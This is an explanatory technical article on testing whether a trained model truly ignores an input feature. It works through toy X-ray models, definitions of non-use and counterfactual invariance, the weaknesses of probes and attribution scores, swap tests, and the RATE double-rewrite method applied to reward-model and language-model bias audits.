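# Interventional tests that a trained model truly ignores an input feature

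## What it means for a model to ignore a feature

A machine-learning model ignores an input feature when changing that feature makes no difference to the model's output. Developers often want this property. For example, a program that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays should use the image of the lungs and not the small tag that a hospital leaves in the corner, and a program that ranks job applicants should not use the name on the CV. Training does not guarantee this. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, its tag predicts disease, and training for accurate predictions will favour a model that uses the tag.

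Interventional tests check whether a model depends on a feature by changing something and comparing the model's behaviour before and after. A tester can swap one hospital's tag for another's, delete the tag, retrain the model on images without it, or alter the intermediate values the model computes. The tests differ in how much work they take and in what a pass establishes. They also test different properties, because "ignore" has several meanings and a model can ignore a feature in one sense but not in another.

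### Intervening on a fixed function

A trained model is a fixed function f that always returns the same output f(x) for the same input x. (If the model draws random numbers, the tester can fix them.) For an X-ray model, let f(x) be a score, with higher scores meaning that disease is more likely. Whether the model uses the tag depends only on f, so the question has an answer even if nobody knows which patients are ill.

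An intervention sets one variable to a value the tester chooses and leaves alone everything that does not depend on it. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) give the standard definition from causal inference in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They describe the world as a set of equations, each computing one variable from its causes. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to trained models. Following the philosopher James Woodward, they treat a factor as a cause of the model's decision if intervening on the factor changes the model's behaviour.

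It matters whether the tester intervenes on a feature or an attribute. The tag is a *feature*, a part of the input that somebody can change by itself. The hospital that took the image is an *attribute*, a fact about the world that shapes several parts of the input at once. It determines the tag, but also the scanner, and so the contrast of the image and the border around it. Anyone with an image editor can change the tag, but intervening on the hospital would require X-raying the same patient, in the same state of health, at the other hospital.

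### Five small models

A real X-ray has so many pixels that nobody can say by inspection what a model depends on. Toy models get round this, because their formulas are in plain view. The five used here take an image with only six binary features:

- t, the hospital's tag (1 if present)
- k, the contrast (1 if high)
- h, the border (1 if wide)
- s, a visible sign of disease, which always equals the true diagnosis
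- g, the patient's orientation, a fair coin toss
- r, a rare flag, set on 1 image in 10,000

The hospital fixes t, k and h, and in the data the three always agree. Half the images carry the tag. The diagnosis is positive for 80% of tagged images and 20% of untagged ones, purely because the two hospitals admit different patients; neither building makes anybody ill. Orientation and the rare flag are independent of each other and of everything else. The models compute these scores:

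- Model A: s
- Model B: s + 0.4 (t XOR g)
- Model C: s + 0.4 majority(t, k, h)
- Model D: s + 0.4k
- Model E: s + 0.4tr

XOR equals 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they agree. The majority function returns the value that at least two of its three arguments share.

Comparing a model's average scores on ordinary tagged and untagged images does not show whether it ignores the tag. Model A averages 0.8 on tagged images and 0.2 on untagged ones, although its formula does not include the tag. This gap of 0.6 comes from differences between the patients in the two groups. Model B averages 1.0 and 0.4, which is the same gap, but flipping the tag changes its score on every image.

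Models C and D are harder still. Since t, k and h always agree, the majority of the three is just k, and the two models return identical scores on every image that the hospitals produce. A third model with the score s + 0.4t would also return those scores, although it depends on the tag and on neither of the other two hospital features. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), a paper on the different meanings of "irrelevant feature", gives a simpler version of the problem. Two features are always equal, and the outcome is half of one plus half of the other. Given either feature, the other adds no information about the outcome, so each is irrelevant by the usual statistical criterion. But the function depends on both, since holding the second at 0 and moving the first from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. More data of the same kind would never reveal this dependence, because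 revealing it requires constructing an input in which the two features differ.

### Four definitions

Write an input as (t, w), where w stands for everything in the image other than the tag.

*Strict non-use* is the strongest property that concerns the tag alone. The output is the same for every value of the tag, whatever the rest of the input is:

f(t, w) = f(t′, w) for all t, t′ and w.

Raskutti and colleagues call this the global functional null and give an equivalent form, in which some function of w alone computes the model's output. They also express it as the condition that the largest change in output, over all pairs of inputs that differ only in the tag, is zero. These pairs include inputs that no hospital would ever produce. The six features allow 64 combinations, but the data contain only the 16 in which t, k and h agree.

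Models A and D satisfy the definition, since neither formula contains t. Model B fails on every input, and model E fails whenever r = 1. Model C fails only when k and h disagree, because the tag then determines the majority and flipping it changes the score by 0.4. This happens in 16 of the 32 pairs of inputs that differ only in the tag, and the hospitals produce none of the images in those 16 pairs.

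*Non-use on the data* drops the strange images. The equation stays the same, but the tester starts only from inputs that actually occur:

f(t, w) = f(t′, w) for all t′ and for every (t, w) that the data source produces.

Model C now passes because k and h agree on every real image, so they already form a majority that the tag cannot overturn. Model E still fails because images with r = 1 do occur, though rarely. The altered image need not come from the data source. In this example it never does, since flipping the tag alone always makes it disagree with the contrast and the border.

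The usefulness of the weaker definition depends on how long the data source stays the same. Suppose one hospital buys a new scanner that changes the contrast but not the border. Model C then starts to depend on the tag for every image from that hospital, even though the model itself has not changed. Model D still does not depend on the tag, though the new scanner could affect it in other ways.

*Approximate non-use* tolerates small changes and rare exceptions. It needs two numbers, an amount ε and a fraction δ:

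P( |f(t, w) − f(t′, w)| > ε for some t′ ) ≤ δ,

where P is the probability over inputs from the data source. In words, changing the tag moves the output by more than ε on at most a fraction δ of inputs. The fairness literature has a close relative of this definition for attributes. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) uses a version, due to Russell and co-workers in 2017, in which the prediction for an individual may shift by at most a fixed tolerance when the protected attribute changes.

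With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/10,000, model E passes because the tag moves its score by 0.4 only on the 1 image in 10,000 that carries the flag. Models A, C and D pass trivially, as their scores do not move at all on the data. Model B fails for any ε below 0.4 and any δ below 1. At ε = 0.4, every model on the list passes, so setting ε too high makes the definition empty. Even a small δ can allow many errors. In a hospital system that processes a million images a year, 1 in 10,000 means 100 images with scores that are off by 0.4 if the tag is wrong. The exceptions can also be concentrated in one group. In model E they all fall on flagged images, so if the flag marked patients with a rare implant, all the errors would affect those patients.

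Strict non-use implies non-use on the data, which implies approximate non-use at every tolerance.

*Counterfactual invariance* is about the attribute, and it stands outside that chain. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the input that would have arisen had the attribute Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

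f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, with probability 1.

Here everything that the attribute causes changes along with it. In the running example, moving the patient to the other hospital flips t, k and h together and leaves s, g and r unchanged. Model A is invariant because, as Kusner and colleagues prove, any function of variables the attribute does not causally influence is invariant to it. Models B, C and D fail because they shift by 0.4 when the patient changes hospital. Model E also fails because it shifts by 0.4 on flagged images, which have a positive probability.

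| Model | Score | Strict non-use of the tag | Non-use on the data | Approximate non-use (ε = 0.1, δ = 1/10,000) | Invariant to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | s + 0.4 (t XOR g) | no | no | no | no |
| C | s + 0.4 majority(t, k, h) | no | yes | yes | no |
| D | s + 0.4k | yes | yes | yes | no |
| E | s + 0.4tr | no | no | yes | no |

Model D is the case that most often causes trouble in practice. It ignores the tag by the strictest possible standard, but still gives a patient a different score depending on the hospital, because the contrast carries the same information and so is a *proxy* for the tag. Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of a certain race like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An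 insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car never looks at race, so it satisfies the standard known as fairness through unawareness. But it charges members of that race more, and would have charged the same person less had their race been different.

In their example, if the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both race and car colour is counterfactually fair, because it uses race to subtract the part of the colour preference that race explains. So a model can use the protected information and still be invariant to it. The same is true of the score s + 0.4(k − t) in the X-ray setting. Moving a patient between hospitals changes k and t together, so k − t stays at zero and the score does not change. But flipping the tag alone changes the score by 0.4 on every image. This model is perfectly invariant to the hospital but fails even approximate non-use of the tag,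 which is the reverse of model D.

A tester therefore has to decide which property matters. Non-use of the tag is enough if the concern is that a technician might attach the wrong one, so model D is acceptable in that case. But if the concern is that patients get different treatment depending on where they were X-rayed, the model needs to satisfy invariance.

The two targets also differ in how far anyone can check them. Anyone with an image editor can change the tag, but establishing strict non-use takes an argument that covers every possible input, which no list of trials on real images can do. Veitch and colleagues say that counterfactual invariance cannot be checked directly, since the image from the other hospital does not exist. Researchers can only look for statistical signs that an invariant model would have to show in ordinary data.

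### Information in the hidden layers

All four definitions concern the model's inputs and outputs. Looking inside the network to see whether it has stored the tag is a different test.

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small separate classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as the presence of the tag, from the list of numbers produced by one layer, or stage, of the network's computation. If the probe predicts well, the layer contains the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, cautions that this is a claim about correlation. A layer can hold leftover information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

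Suppose model A copies all six features into its first layer but passes only s to the output. A probe on the first layer finds the tag with 100% accuracy, yet the model still meets strict non-use. Model D could mislead a tester even more. If its first layer holds only s and k, a probe for the tag still scores 100% because k equals t in all the data, even though the layer doesn't contain the tag.

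A probe can also miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose that model B's last layer holds two numbers, s and the value of t XOR g. Orientation is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the tag is, so t XOR g is too, and a probe can't use it to predict the tag. The probe can do no better than predict the tag from s, which is right 80% of the time. It would be equally accurate on a version of model A whose last layer held only s, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models, even though every flip of the tag changes model B's score.

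Evidence from real networks supports the same conclusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between information that can be decoded from a layer and information that later computation uses. It cites Ravichander and co-workers, who found that language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require, and Elazar and co-workers, who found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much a property matters to the model's behaviour.

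*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's internal values into many components and ranked them in two ways, by how closely they aligned with a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Disabling components that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than disabling the same number of random components, or the same number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe. So probes do sometimes find components the model uses, but it took the intervention to show which components those were.

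### Attribution scores

To check whether a model ignores the tag, many practitioners would first compute an *attribution score*, a number that credits part of the model's output to one feature. Software for computing these scores is widely available, but with the most popular methods, a score close to zero does not imply that the model ignores the tag. A model with one feature, whose output is a parabola in that feature, is enough to show why.

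*Integrated gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, compares the input x with a reference input b, the *baseline*. For images this is often a black picture. The method travels in a straight line from b to x, adds up the slope of the output with respect to feature i along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has moved:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + a(x − b)) da.

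Now take a model with a single feature and the function f(x) = 4x(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 1. The slope is 4 − 8x, so the score is

∫₀¹ (4 − 8a) da = f(1) − f(0) = 0.

Integrated gradients gives the feature a score of zero, even though the output depends only on that feature. The output is 1 at x = 0.5, and the slope at the input is −4, so even a tiny change to the feature would move the output. The slopes add up to +1 between 0 and 0.5 and to −1 between 0.5 and 1, so they cancel. Raskutti and colleagues state that, in general, integrated gradients gives a feature a score of zero if the function does not depend on it along the path, but that the function can still depend on a feature that scores zero.

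A nonzero integrated gradients score, computed exactly, proves that the model depends on the feature somewhere along the path from baseline to input. A zero score shows only that the slopes along the path sum to zero, with one exception. If the input and baseline differ in a single feature, the score equals the difference between the two outputs, so an exact zero means that those two values of the feature give the same output. Running the model on the input and the baseline would show this too.

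Switching methods does not help much. The simplest alternative, a saliency map, uses only the slope at the input. For the parabola, this works at x = 1 but fails at x = 0.5, where the curve peaks and the slope is zero. Raskutti and colleagues found the same problem on real images when they applied several attribution methods to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using ten pictures of a zero. The saliency maps were nearly blank for the pictures that the network classified correctly. The network still used the pixels, but its output was so near its maximum that small changes to any one of them had little effect.

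Another popular family of methods, including the well-known SHAP, uses the *Shapley value* from game theory. These methods reveal an input's features one at a time, record how much the expected output changes with each, and average each feature's changes over all possible orders. The result depends heavily on how the method fills in the features that are still hidden.

One option is to draw the hidden features from the data independently of the revealed ones. For model E, the tag's score on an ordinary tagged image without the rare flag is then 0.00001, which a tester would surely round to zero, although the tag is worth 0.4 on a flagged image. For model B, the tag's score is +0.1 on half the images and −0.1 on the other half, so averaging the signed scores over the data would give exactly zero for a feature that affects every image.

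The other option is to fill in hidden features with values that are likely given the revealed ones. This produces errors of the opposite kind. For a tagged image of a sick patient, revealing the tag raises model A's expected score from 0.5 to 0.8, because tagged patients are more often ill. After averaging over all orders in which features can be revealed, the tag receives an attribution score of 0.075. Model A does not use the tag, so this score reflects only the correlation between tags and illness among the patients.

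*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large class of methods cannot avoid these problems. The theorem assumes that the method satisfies *completeness* and *linearity*. Completeness means that the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline (or the average output, if the method uses many baselines). Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both. The theorem also requires the models to come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

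Suppose a tester wants to use the scores to learn how the model behaves around a given input, for instance whether changing a feature by a certain amount leaves the output unchanged. By the theorem, for any decision rule the tester applies to the scores, the chance of detecting a real dependence is, in the worst case over models in the class, no higher than the chance of raising a false alarm, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

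With one feature, completeness alone fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). The constant function f(x) = 0 and the parabola 4x(1 − x) therefore get the same score, and a rule that uses only the score can't distinguish them. If it reports "no dependence" for the constant function 90% of the time, it does the same for the parabola. With many features, completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so the argument also needs linearity. Suppose we add to the model a term that depends on one feature alone, is zero everywhere near the input, and takes some other value at the baseline. Under integrated gradients or SHAP, the feature's score shifts by an amount that depends on the term's value at the baseline. Choosing that value can therefore give the feature any score without changing the model near the input.

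The theorem does not apply to linear models. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its behaviour far from the input cannot differ from its behaviour nearby. A zero score for a feature whose value differs from the baseline therefore means that the feature has no effect. The theorem also does not apply to questions about infinitesimally small changes, whose effect the slope at the input measures by definition.

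This is a worst case. Trained networks are not built to defeat attribution methods, and the scores may be a decent guide to many of them. But a tester cannot tell from the scores alone whether a given network is one of those, and later work weakens the objection further. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of one prediction informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be, by a standard measure from learning theory. Explanations based on slopes are uninformative if all one knows is that the function is differentiable, but become informative if it is also known to have small slopes and little curvature. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth, but becomes informative if the trees are known to be shallow. Such knowledge is missing for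 a large network of unknown smoothness. Günther and colleagues doubt that such explanations, as they stand, could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. The tester first specifies which feature to change, how to change it, on which inputs, and how large a change in output would matter. The tester then makes those changes, runs the model, and counts how often the output changes by at least that much. The number of runs grows with the number of values the feature can take. A tag that is either present or absent needs only two runs per image.

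## Swapping the feature and comparing predictions

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and run the model again. In a *swap test*, the tester gives the feature another value that it takes in real inputs and compares the two outputs. For the hospital's tag, the procedure is:

1. Choose a sample of real images from both hospitals.
2. In a copy of each image, change the tag to the other hospital's version.
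3. Leave the rest of the copy exactly as it was.
4. Run the model on the original and the copy under the same settings, and record both scores.

In the running example, one hospital leaves a tag and the other does not, so the swap adds or removes the tag. Half of all real images have the tag, so images with and without it are both common. If every hospital left a tag, deleting it would create a kind of image that was absent from the training data, which is a problem for removal tests.

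Pasting a new tag into an X-ray in step 3 may leave a faint edge, and the model may react to it. A simple control is to cut out an image's own tag and paste it back in. If this sham edit changes the model's score, part of a real swap's effect comes from the editing.

### What to compute from the pairs

For image i, let wᵢ be everything other than the tag, and let

dᵢ = f(1, wᵢ) − f(0, wᵢ),

which is the score with the tag minus the score without it. Testers summarise these differences over n images in four main ways:

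- The *average signed change* is the mean of dᵢ.
- The *average absolute change* is the mean of |dᵢ|.
- The *rate of changed decisions* is the share of images for which the two scores fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, such as the score above which a doctor reviews the image.
- The *largest change* is the biggest |dᵢ| in the sample.

Non-use on the data means that swapping the feature doesn't change the prediction for any image the hospitals produce. For approximate non-use, the tester calculates the share of images whose prediction changes by more than ε (|dᵢ| > ε) and compares it with δ.

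The average signed change is the easiest of the four to misread. In model B, which computes s + 0.4 (t XOR g), adding the tag raises the score by 0.4 when the orientation g is 0 and lowers it by 0.4 when g is 1. Each orientation occurs in half the images, so the signed changes average zero. Every score changes by 0.4 in one direction or the other, so the average absolute change and the largest change are both 0.4.

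The rate of changed decisions can also miss model B's use of the feature. The swap moves model B's scores only between 0 and 0.4 or between 1 and 1.4, so it never changes a decision when the cut-off is 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, it changes the decision for every healthy patient, which is half the sample. A tester who records only decisions may therefore not detect the effect until somebody adjusts the cut-off.

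Both problems occur in real systems. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) audited models that choose from a fixed set of answers and attach a probability to each. When the text did not settle a question about people, one commercial model declined to pick anyone 99.5% of the time. Its choices looked unbiased, but the probabilities it gave to the other answers leaned towards the stereotype.

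In another test, they showed each model two sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and asked whether the first was the more stereotypical. They then swapped the order and asked again. In the most extreme case, the probability of the right answer was 1.00 in one order and 0.005 in the other. The average is 0.50, the same as for a model that gives each answer a probability of one half in both orders, so the average alone doesn't show that whether the model was right depended almost entirely on the order.

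When a feature has many values, the tester must also choose how to combine the changes from different swaps. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) studied a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2% likely. The paper's metric swaps the identity term in a comment for each of the others on a list of 50 and averages the absolute changes. Averaging can make a large change on one swap look small. If a model reacted to one term and treated the other 49 alike, a comment containing one of those 49 might show a change of 0.96 on one swap and none on the other 48, for an average of about 0.02. The paper's formal definition of fairness is stricter than the metric because it requires the change from every swap to stay within a tolerance.

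Garg and colleagues also point out that some swaps ought to change the output. A good toxicity classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult. They therefore concentrate on comments that human raters had judged non-toxic, where they expect such cases to be rarer.

Some inputs have no valid swap, and the tester has to decide how to count them. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models less dependent on surface cues, assigns such inputs a sensitivity of zero. (A *reward model* scores a language model's responses, usually to guide its training.) An audit that did the same would count untested inputs as passes. It is safer to leave them out of the averages and report how many there were.

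### Noise between runs

A swap test attributes any difference between the two outputs to the feature, which is valid only if the same input always gives the same output. Language models that run on a provider's servers often give different outputs for the same input, even with random sampling turned off.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five language models on emergency-room triage. They wrote 9,346 pairs of short case descriptions from real hospital records, changing only the patient's gender and first name within each pair. Each model assigned every description an urgency level from 1 to 5. The level changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, the lowest rate, and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, the highest. Yet Nemotron put women and men in the two most urgent levels at rates that differed by only 0.7 percentage points.

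This looks like model B, with many changes that cancel on average, but random variation between runs would produce the same pattern. To measure that variation, Young and Matthews ran 500 descriptions through Gemini-3-Flash twice and got a different level in 2 of the 499 valid pairs, or 0.4%. They did not do this for the other four models, and instead attributed rates below 5% to chance.

Another of their experiments suggests that 5% was too low. They removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each case, which should leave two identical texts. Gemini's rate of changed levels fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, as expected if gender and name had caused the changes. The rate barely changed for DeepSeek-V3.1 (12.0% to 11.9%), and it rose for Mistral-Small-3.2 (12.7% to 13.5%) and Nemotron (43.8% to 63.5%). For these three models, most of the changed levels may have nothing to do with gender.

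The direction of the changes is better evidence, since random noise should not favour either sex. When DeepSeek's level differed within a pair, the woman got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. With the identifying details removed, the ratio was 1.00. So DeepSeek seems to depend on gender or name, which the rate of changed levels could not have shown.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel across subgroups. For GPT-4.1-Nano, the overall ratio was 1.11, close to even, but it was 0.80 for patients under 45 and 1.68 for those 65 and over. If that difference is not due to chance, older women and younger men are both disadvantaged, which is visible only when the results are split by age. Similarly, splitting model B's images by orientation would show +0.4 in one half and −0.4 in the other.

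Standardised effect sizes also introduce noise. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that stand in for human survey respondents, divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. With 100 respondents, repeated runs without a swap gave an effect of about 0.09, so the audit treats values near 0.09 as indistinguishable from noise. The measure also exaggerates small but uniform effects. If a swap shifts every answer by nearly the same small amount, the standard deviation is close to zero and the standardised effect is large. Reporting the average change in its original units as well avoids this confusion.

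### Running the swap in both directions

Testing only whether predictions change when the tag is removed from tagged images can miss a model's dependence on the tag. For example, suppose a model has the score s + 0.4t(1 − k), which uses the tag only when the contrast is low. Tagged images always have high contrast, so removing their tags doesn't change the score. Untagged images have low contrast, and adding a tag to any of them raises the score by 0.4. The model would pass the removal test even though its score depends on the tag in half of all images.

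This happens because the two groups differ in more than the feature, so each direction of the swap tests the model in contexts where one value of the feature naturally occurs. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which looks for the reasons behind a reward model's scores, keeps a suspected bias only if it passes a counterfactual test in both directions.

The definition of dᵢ above always subtracts the untagged score from the tagged one, so that the effects of adding and removing the tag don't cancel. If we subtracted the original score from the altered one instead, a model with the score s + 0.4t would give +0.4 on untagged images and −0.4 on tagged ones, and the average would be zero. *Plausible but Not Valid* does the equivalent when it swaps the gender, job role or education of a simulated respondent, so that a positive number always means a move towards the same group.

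### Swapping several features together

Swapping only the tag on real images never changes the score of model C, which takes the majority of tag, contrast and border, or of model D, which uses the contrast but not the tag. Both models pass the test, and this result is correct if the claim being tested is that the model doesn't use the tag on the data.

A *joint swap* changes the tag, contrast and border together. It changes both models' predictions by 0.4 on every image, because the majority flips in model C and the contrast flips in model D. In this example, the altered image is exactly the one the other hospital would have taken, so the test checks counterfactual invariance.

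| Model | Average signed change | Average absolute change | Changed decisions (cut-off 0.3) | Largest change | Average absolute change, joint swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.005% | 0.4 | 0.00004 |

All columns except the last refer to swapping only the tag, across the whole population of images. A sample might contain no flagged images, and then every entry for model E would be zero.

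With real data, nobody has a complete list of what the hospital affects, and a joint swap that omits something can miss the dependence. Swapping the tag and border but not the contrast exposes model C, since two of its three votes change, but model D still passes. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which studies language models that simulate how different groups respond to misinformation, warns that a low rate of changed outputs in its own swaps does not rule out demographic effects that reach the model through correlated information.

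Joint swaps can also miss a dependence that single swaps detect. For example, the score s + 0.4(k − t) fails the single swap but passes the joint one, so it makes sense to run both.

Young and Matthews did this for gender and first name. When they changed only the stated gender and the pronouns, DeepSeek's ratio of less urgent levels for women to those for men was 1.57. Changing only the name, to another common among people of the same gender and race, gave 1.02, so replacing a name does not by itself shift the results in either direction. Changing both gave 2.15. The gender swap alone may have had a smaller effect because the name still suggested the original gender, as when a patient's record says "male" but the name is still Keisha.

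Their equivalent results for Gemini are harder to interpret. The level changed in 19.2% of pairs with the gender swap, 18.5% with the name swap and only 11.7% with both. But Young and Matthews ran the single swaps through a different hosting service from the originals. A third condition on that service removed the name and gender but kept the age, and the level changed in a similar 18.0% of pairs. The change of service may have caused many of these changes, which is why step 4 of the procedure specifies the same settings.

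### Attributes that nobody can edit cleanly

A tester can change a tag by editing a fixed patch of pixels. To test whether a reward model favours responses with a positive tone, however, the tester has to rewrite the response, because no single part of the text contains the tone. Rewriting also changes other features of the response.

Comparing the average reward of positive and negative responses in a dataset does not isolate the effect of tone. If the negative responses also contain more typos, the comparison mixes the effects of tone and typos, just as comparing tagged and untagged images mixes the effects of the tag and the patients' health.

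Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, propose a method that works with imperfect rewrites. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect, a standard notion from causal inference:

average effect = E[ R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0)) ].

Here R is the reward, x is the prompt, and y(1) and y(0) are versions of a response that differ only in the attribute, with 1 for positive tone and 0 for negative. They also define the same average over only the responses that were originally positive, and over only those that were originally negative. These two averages can differ substantially, for the same reason that the two directions of a tag swap can.

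In practice, only one of y(1) and y(0) exists. The obvious substitute for the other is a rewrite by a language model told to change only the tone. Re(y, 0) denotes a rewrite of y with a negative tone, and Re(y, 1) denotes one with a positive tone. A rewrite's error is the difference between its reward and the reward of the perfect counterfactual. This error can't be measured because the perfect counterfactual is unavailable. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, divides what can affect such a comparison into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality the grader is meant to judge, other side effects of rewriting, and noise between runs.

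The solution in RATE is to rewrite twice. For a response that starts out positive, the estimate of the effect is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

The tester turns a positive response negative, turns the result positive again, and compares the two rewrites, leaving out the original. For a response that starts out negative, the order is reversed, and the estimate is R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). If rewriting always tidies the text, both texts being compared have been tidied. The sham edit works the same way, because both images have been through the editor.

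Suppose a reward model ignores tone but scores a response 0.3 higher if it has no typos. A positive response with typos scores 1.0. The rewriter makes it negative and also corrects the typos without being asked, so the rewrite scores 1.3. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3, which wrongly suggests that positive tone lowers the score. RATE instead compares the first rewrite with a second one, which is positive and still free of typos. The second rewrite also scores 1.3, so the estimated effect of tone is 1.3 − 1.3 = 0.

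For a negative response with typos, a single rewrite gives the opposite error, 1.3 − 1.0 = +0.3. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, the errors would cancel and the average would happen to be right. But if only the positive responses contain typos, the errors are −0.3 and 0, and the average over a balanced dataset is −0.15.

### When the second rewrite does not help

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are correct on average, and converge to the true value as the dataset grows, under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. For example, the rewriter must be as likely to correct typos when making a text negative as when making it positive. The second is that the reward is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and everything rewriting leaves unchanged, and one that depends on the side effects. They present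 these as sufficient conditions, to show that the method can work, and don't claim that they hold in general.

The false effect returns if the rewriter's other changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter tidies a text when making it positive and makes it sloppier when making it negative, perhaps because angry reviews on the internet are often sloppy. Every positive rewrite then scores 1.3 and every negative one 1.0. RATE reports an effect of +0.3 whether the responses started out positive or negative, even though the reward model ignores tone, so agreement between the two directions doesn't show that the effect is real.

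The same fault can produce a false pass. If a reward model adds 0.3 to the score for positive tone and 0.3 for brevity, and the rewriter makes its negative versions shorter, the two effects cancel and RATE's estimate of the effect of tone is zero.

Additivity can fail as well. A reward model might add 0.3 for positive tone, but only in texts with typos. Tone would then affect the scores of original responses that contain typos, but the rewriter removes all the typos, so both rewrites get the same score and RATE estimates no effect. More data would not help, because RATE never compares a pair of texts with typos.

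Even when both assumptions hold, the method can also miss effects that differ in sign between prompts. The side effects cancel in expectation but not necessarily in each pair, so the method has to average signed differences, the statistic for which model B scores zero. A reward model that favoured positive tone in answers about films and penalised it equally in answers about illness could get an overall estimate of zero. Taking absolute values would not fix this, because random differences between rewrites would then add up instead of cancelling. The tester can detect such effects by computing separate estimates for different kinds of prompt, provided they think of the right way to divide the prompts.

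### How well RATE worked in experiments

Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by asking whether starting a review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably does not. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, with typos in 30% of the words, the original review scored −7.6. The first rewrite, which started with a consonant, and the second, which started with a vowel again, both scored −5.6. The single-rewrite comparison therefore gives an effect of −2.0, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the share of typos grew, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

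A second experiment tested whether a sentiment classifier, used in place of a reward model, responds to length. The researchers selected more than 9,000 reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate closely followed this share. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became steadily more negative, and the RATE estimate hardly changed. Another test used 5,148 responses of varying helpfulness, where the true effect of helpfulness on a reward model should be positive. As the researchers made the helpful responses more complex, the naive estimate rose, while the RATE estimate again stayed nearly constant.

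The choice of method also affects conclusions about reward models in use. For several leading models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be largely an artefact of naive comparisons. One model, built to correct an earlier model's biases, including its length bias, showed less improvement under RATE than under the naive comparison.

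These experiments support the double rewrite for side effects such as correcting typos, which the rewriter (GPT-4o) did nearly every time in either direction. They are weaker evidence for using it on attributes such as helpfulness, where improving a response could easily have different side effects from worsening it. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem inside the reward model. It learns a separate component for the changes that all its rewrites share, so that it does not attribute those changes to length or confidence.

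### An automated search for biases

RATE assumes that the tester already has an attribute in mind. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice of attribute. The researchers asked seven language models to decide whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 inputs), approve a loan (2,500) or admit a student to university (1,500). The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3.

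For each task, another language model reads 30 representative inputs and proposes concepts that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or how formal the writing is. It also describes, for each concept, one edit that strengthens the concept and one that weakens it. A second language model applies these edits to produce two versions of each input. As in RATE, both versions are edited texts, but here the strengthening and weakening edits may have different side effects.

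A filter removes concepts whose edits also change too many other things. A third language model rates up to 100 pairs per concept on a scale of 1 to 5 for how cleanly each pair isolates the concept. The filter keeps a concept if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5. It removed 235 of 556 concepts, including 167 of the 257 for hiring. CV length was removed because the longer CVs also listed more achievements. School prestige was removed because the editor often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a lower qualification from a community college. Adding "(he/him)" after a name passed the filter easily.

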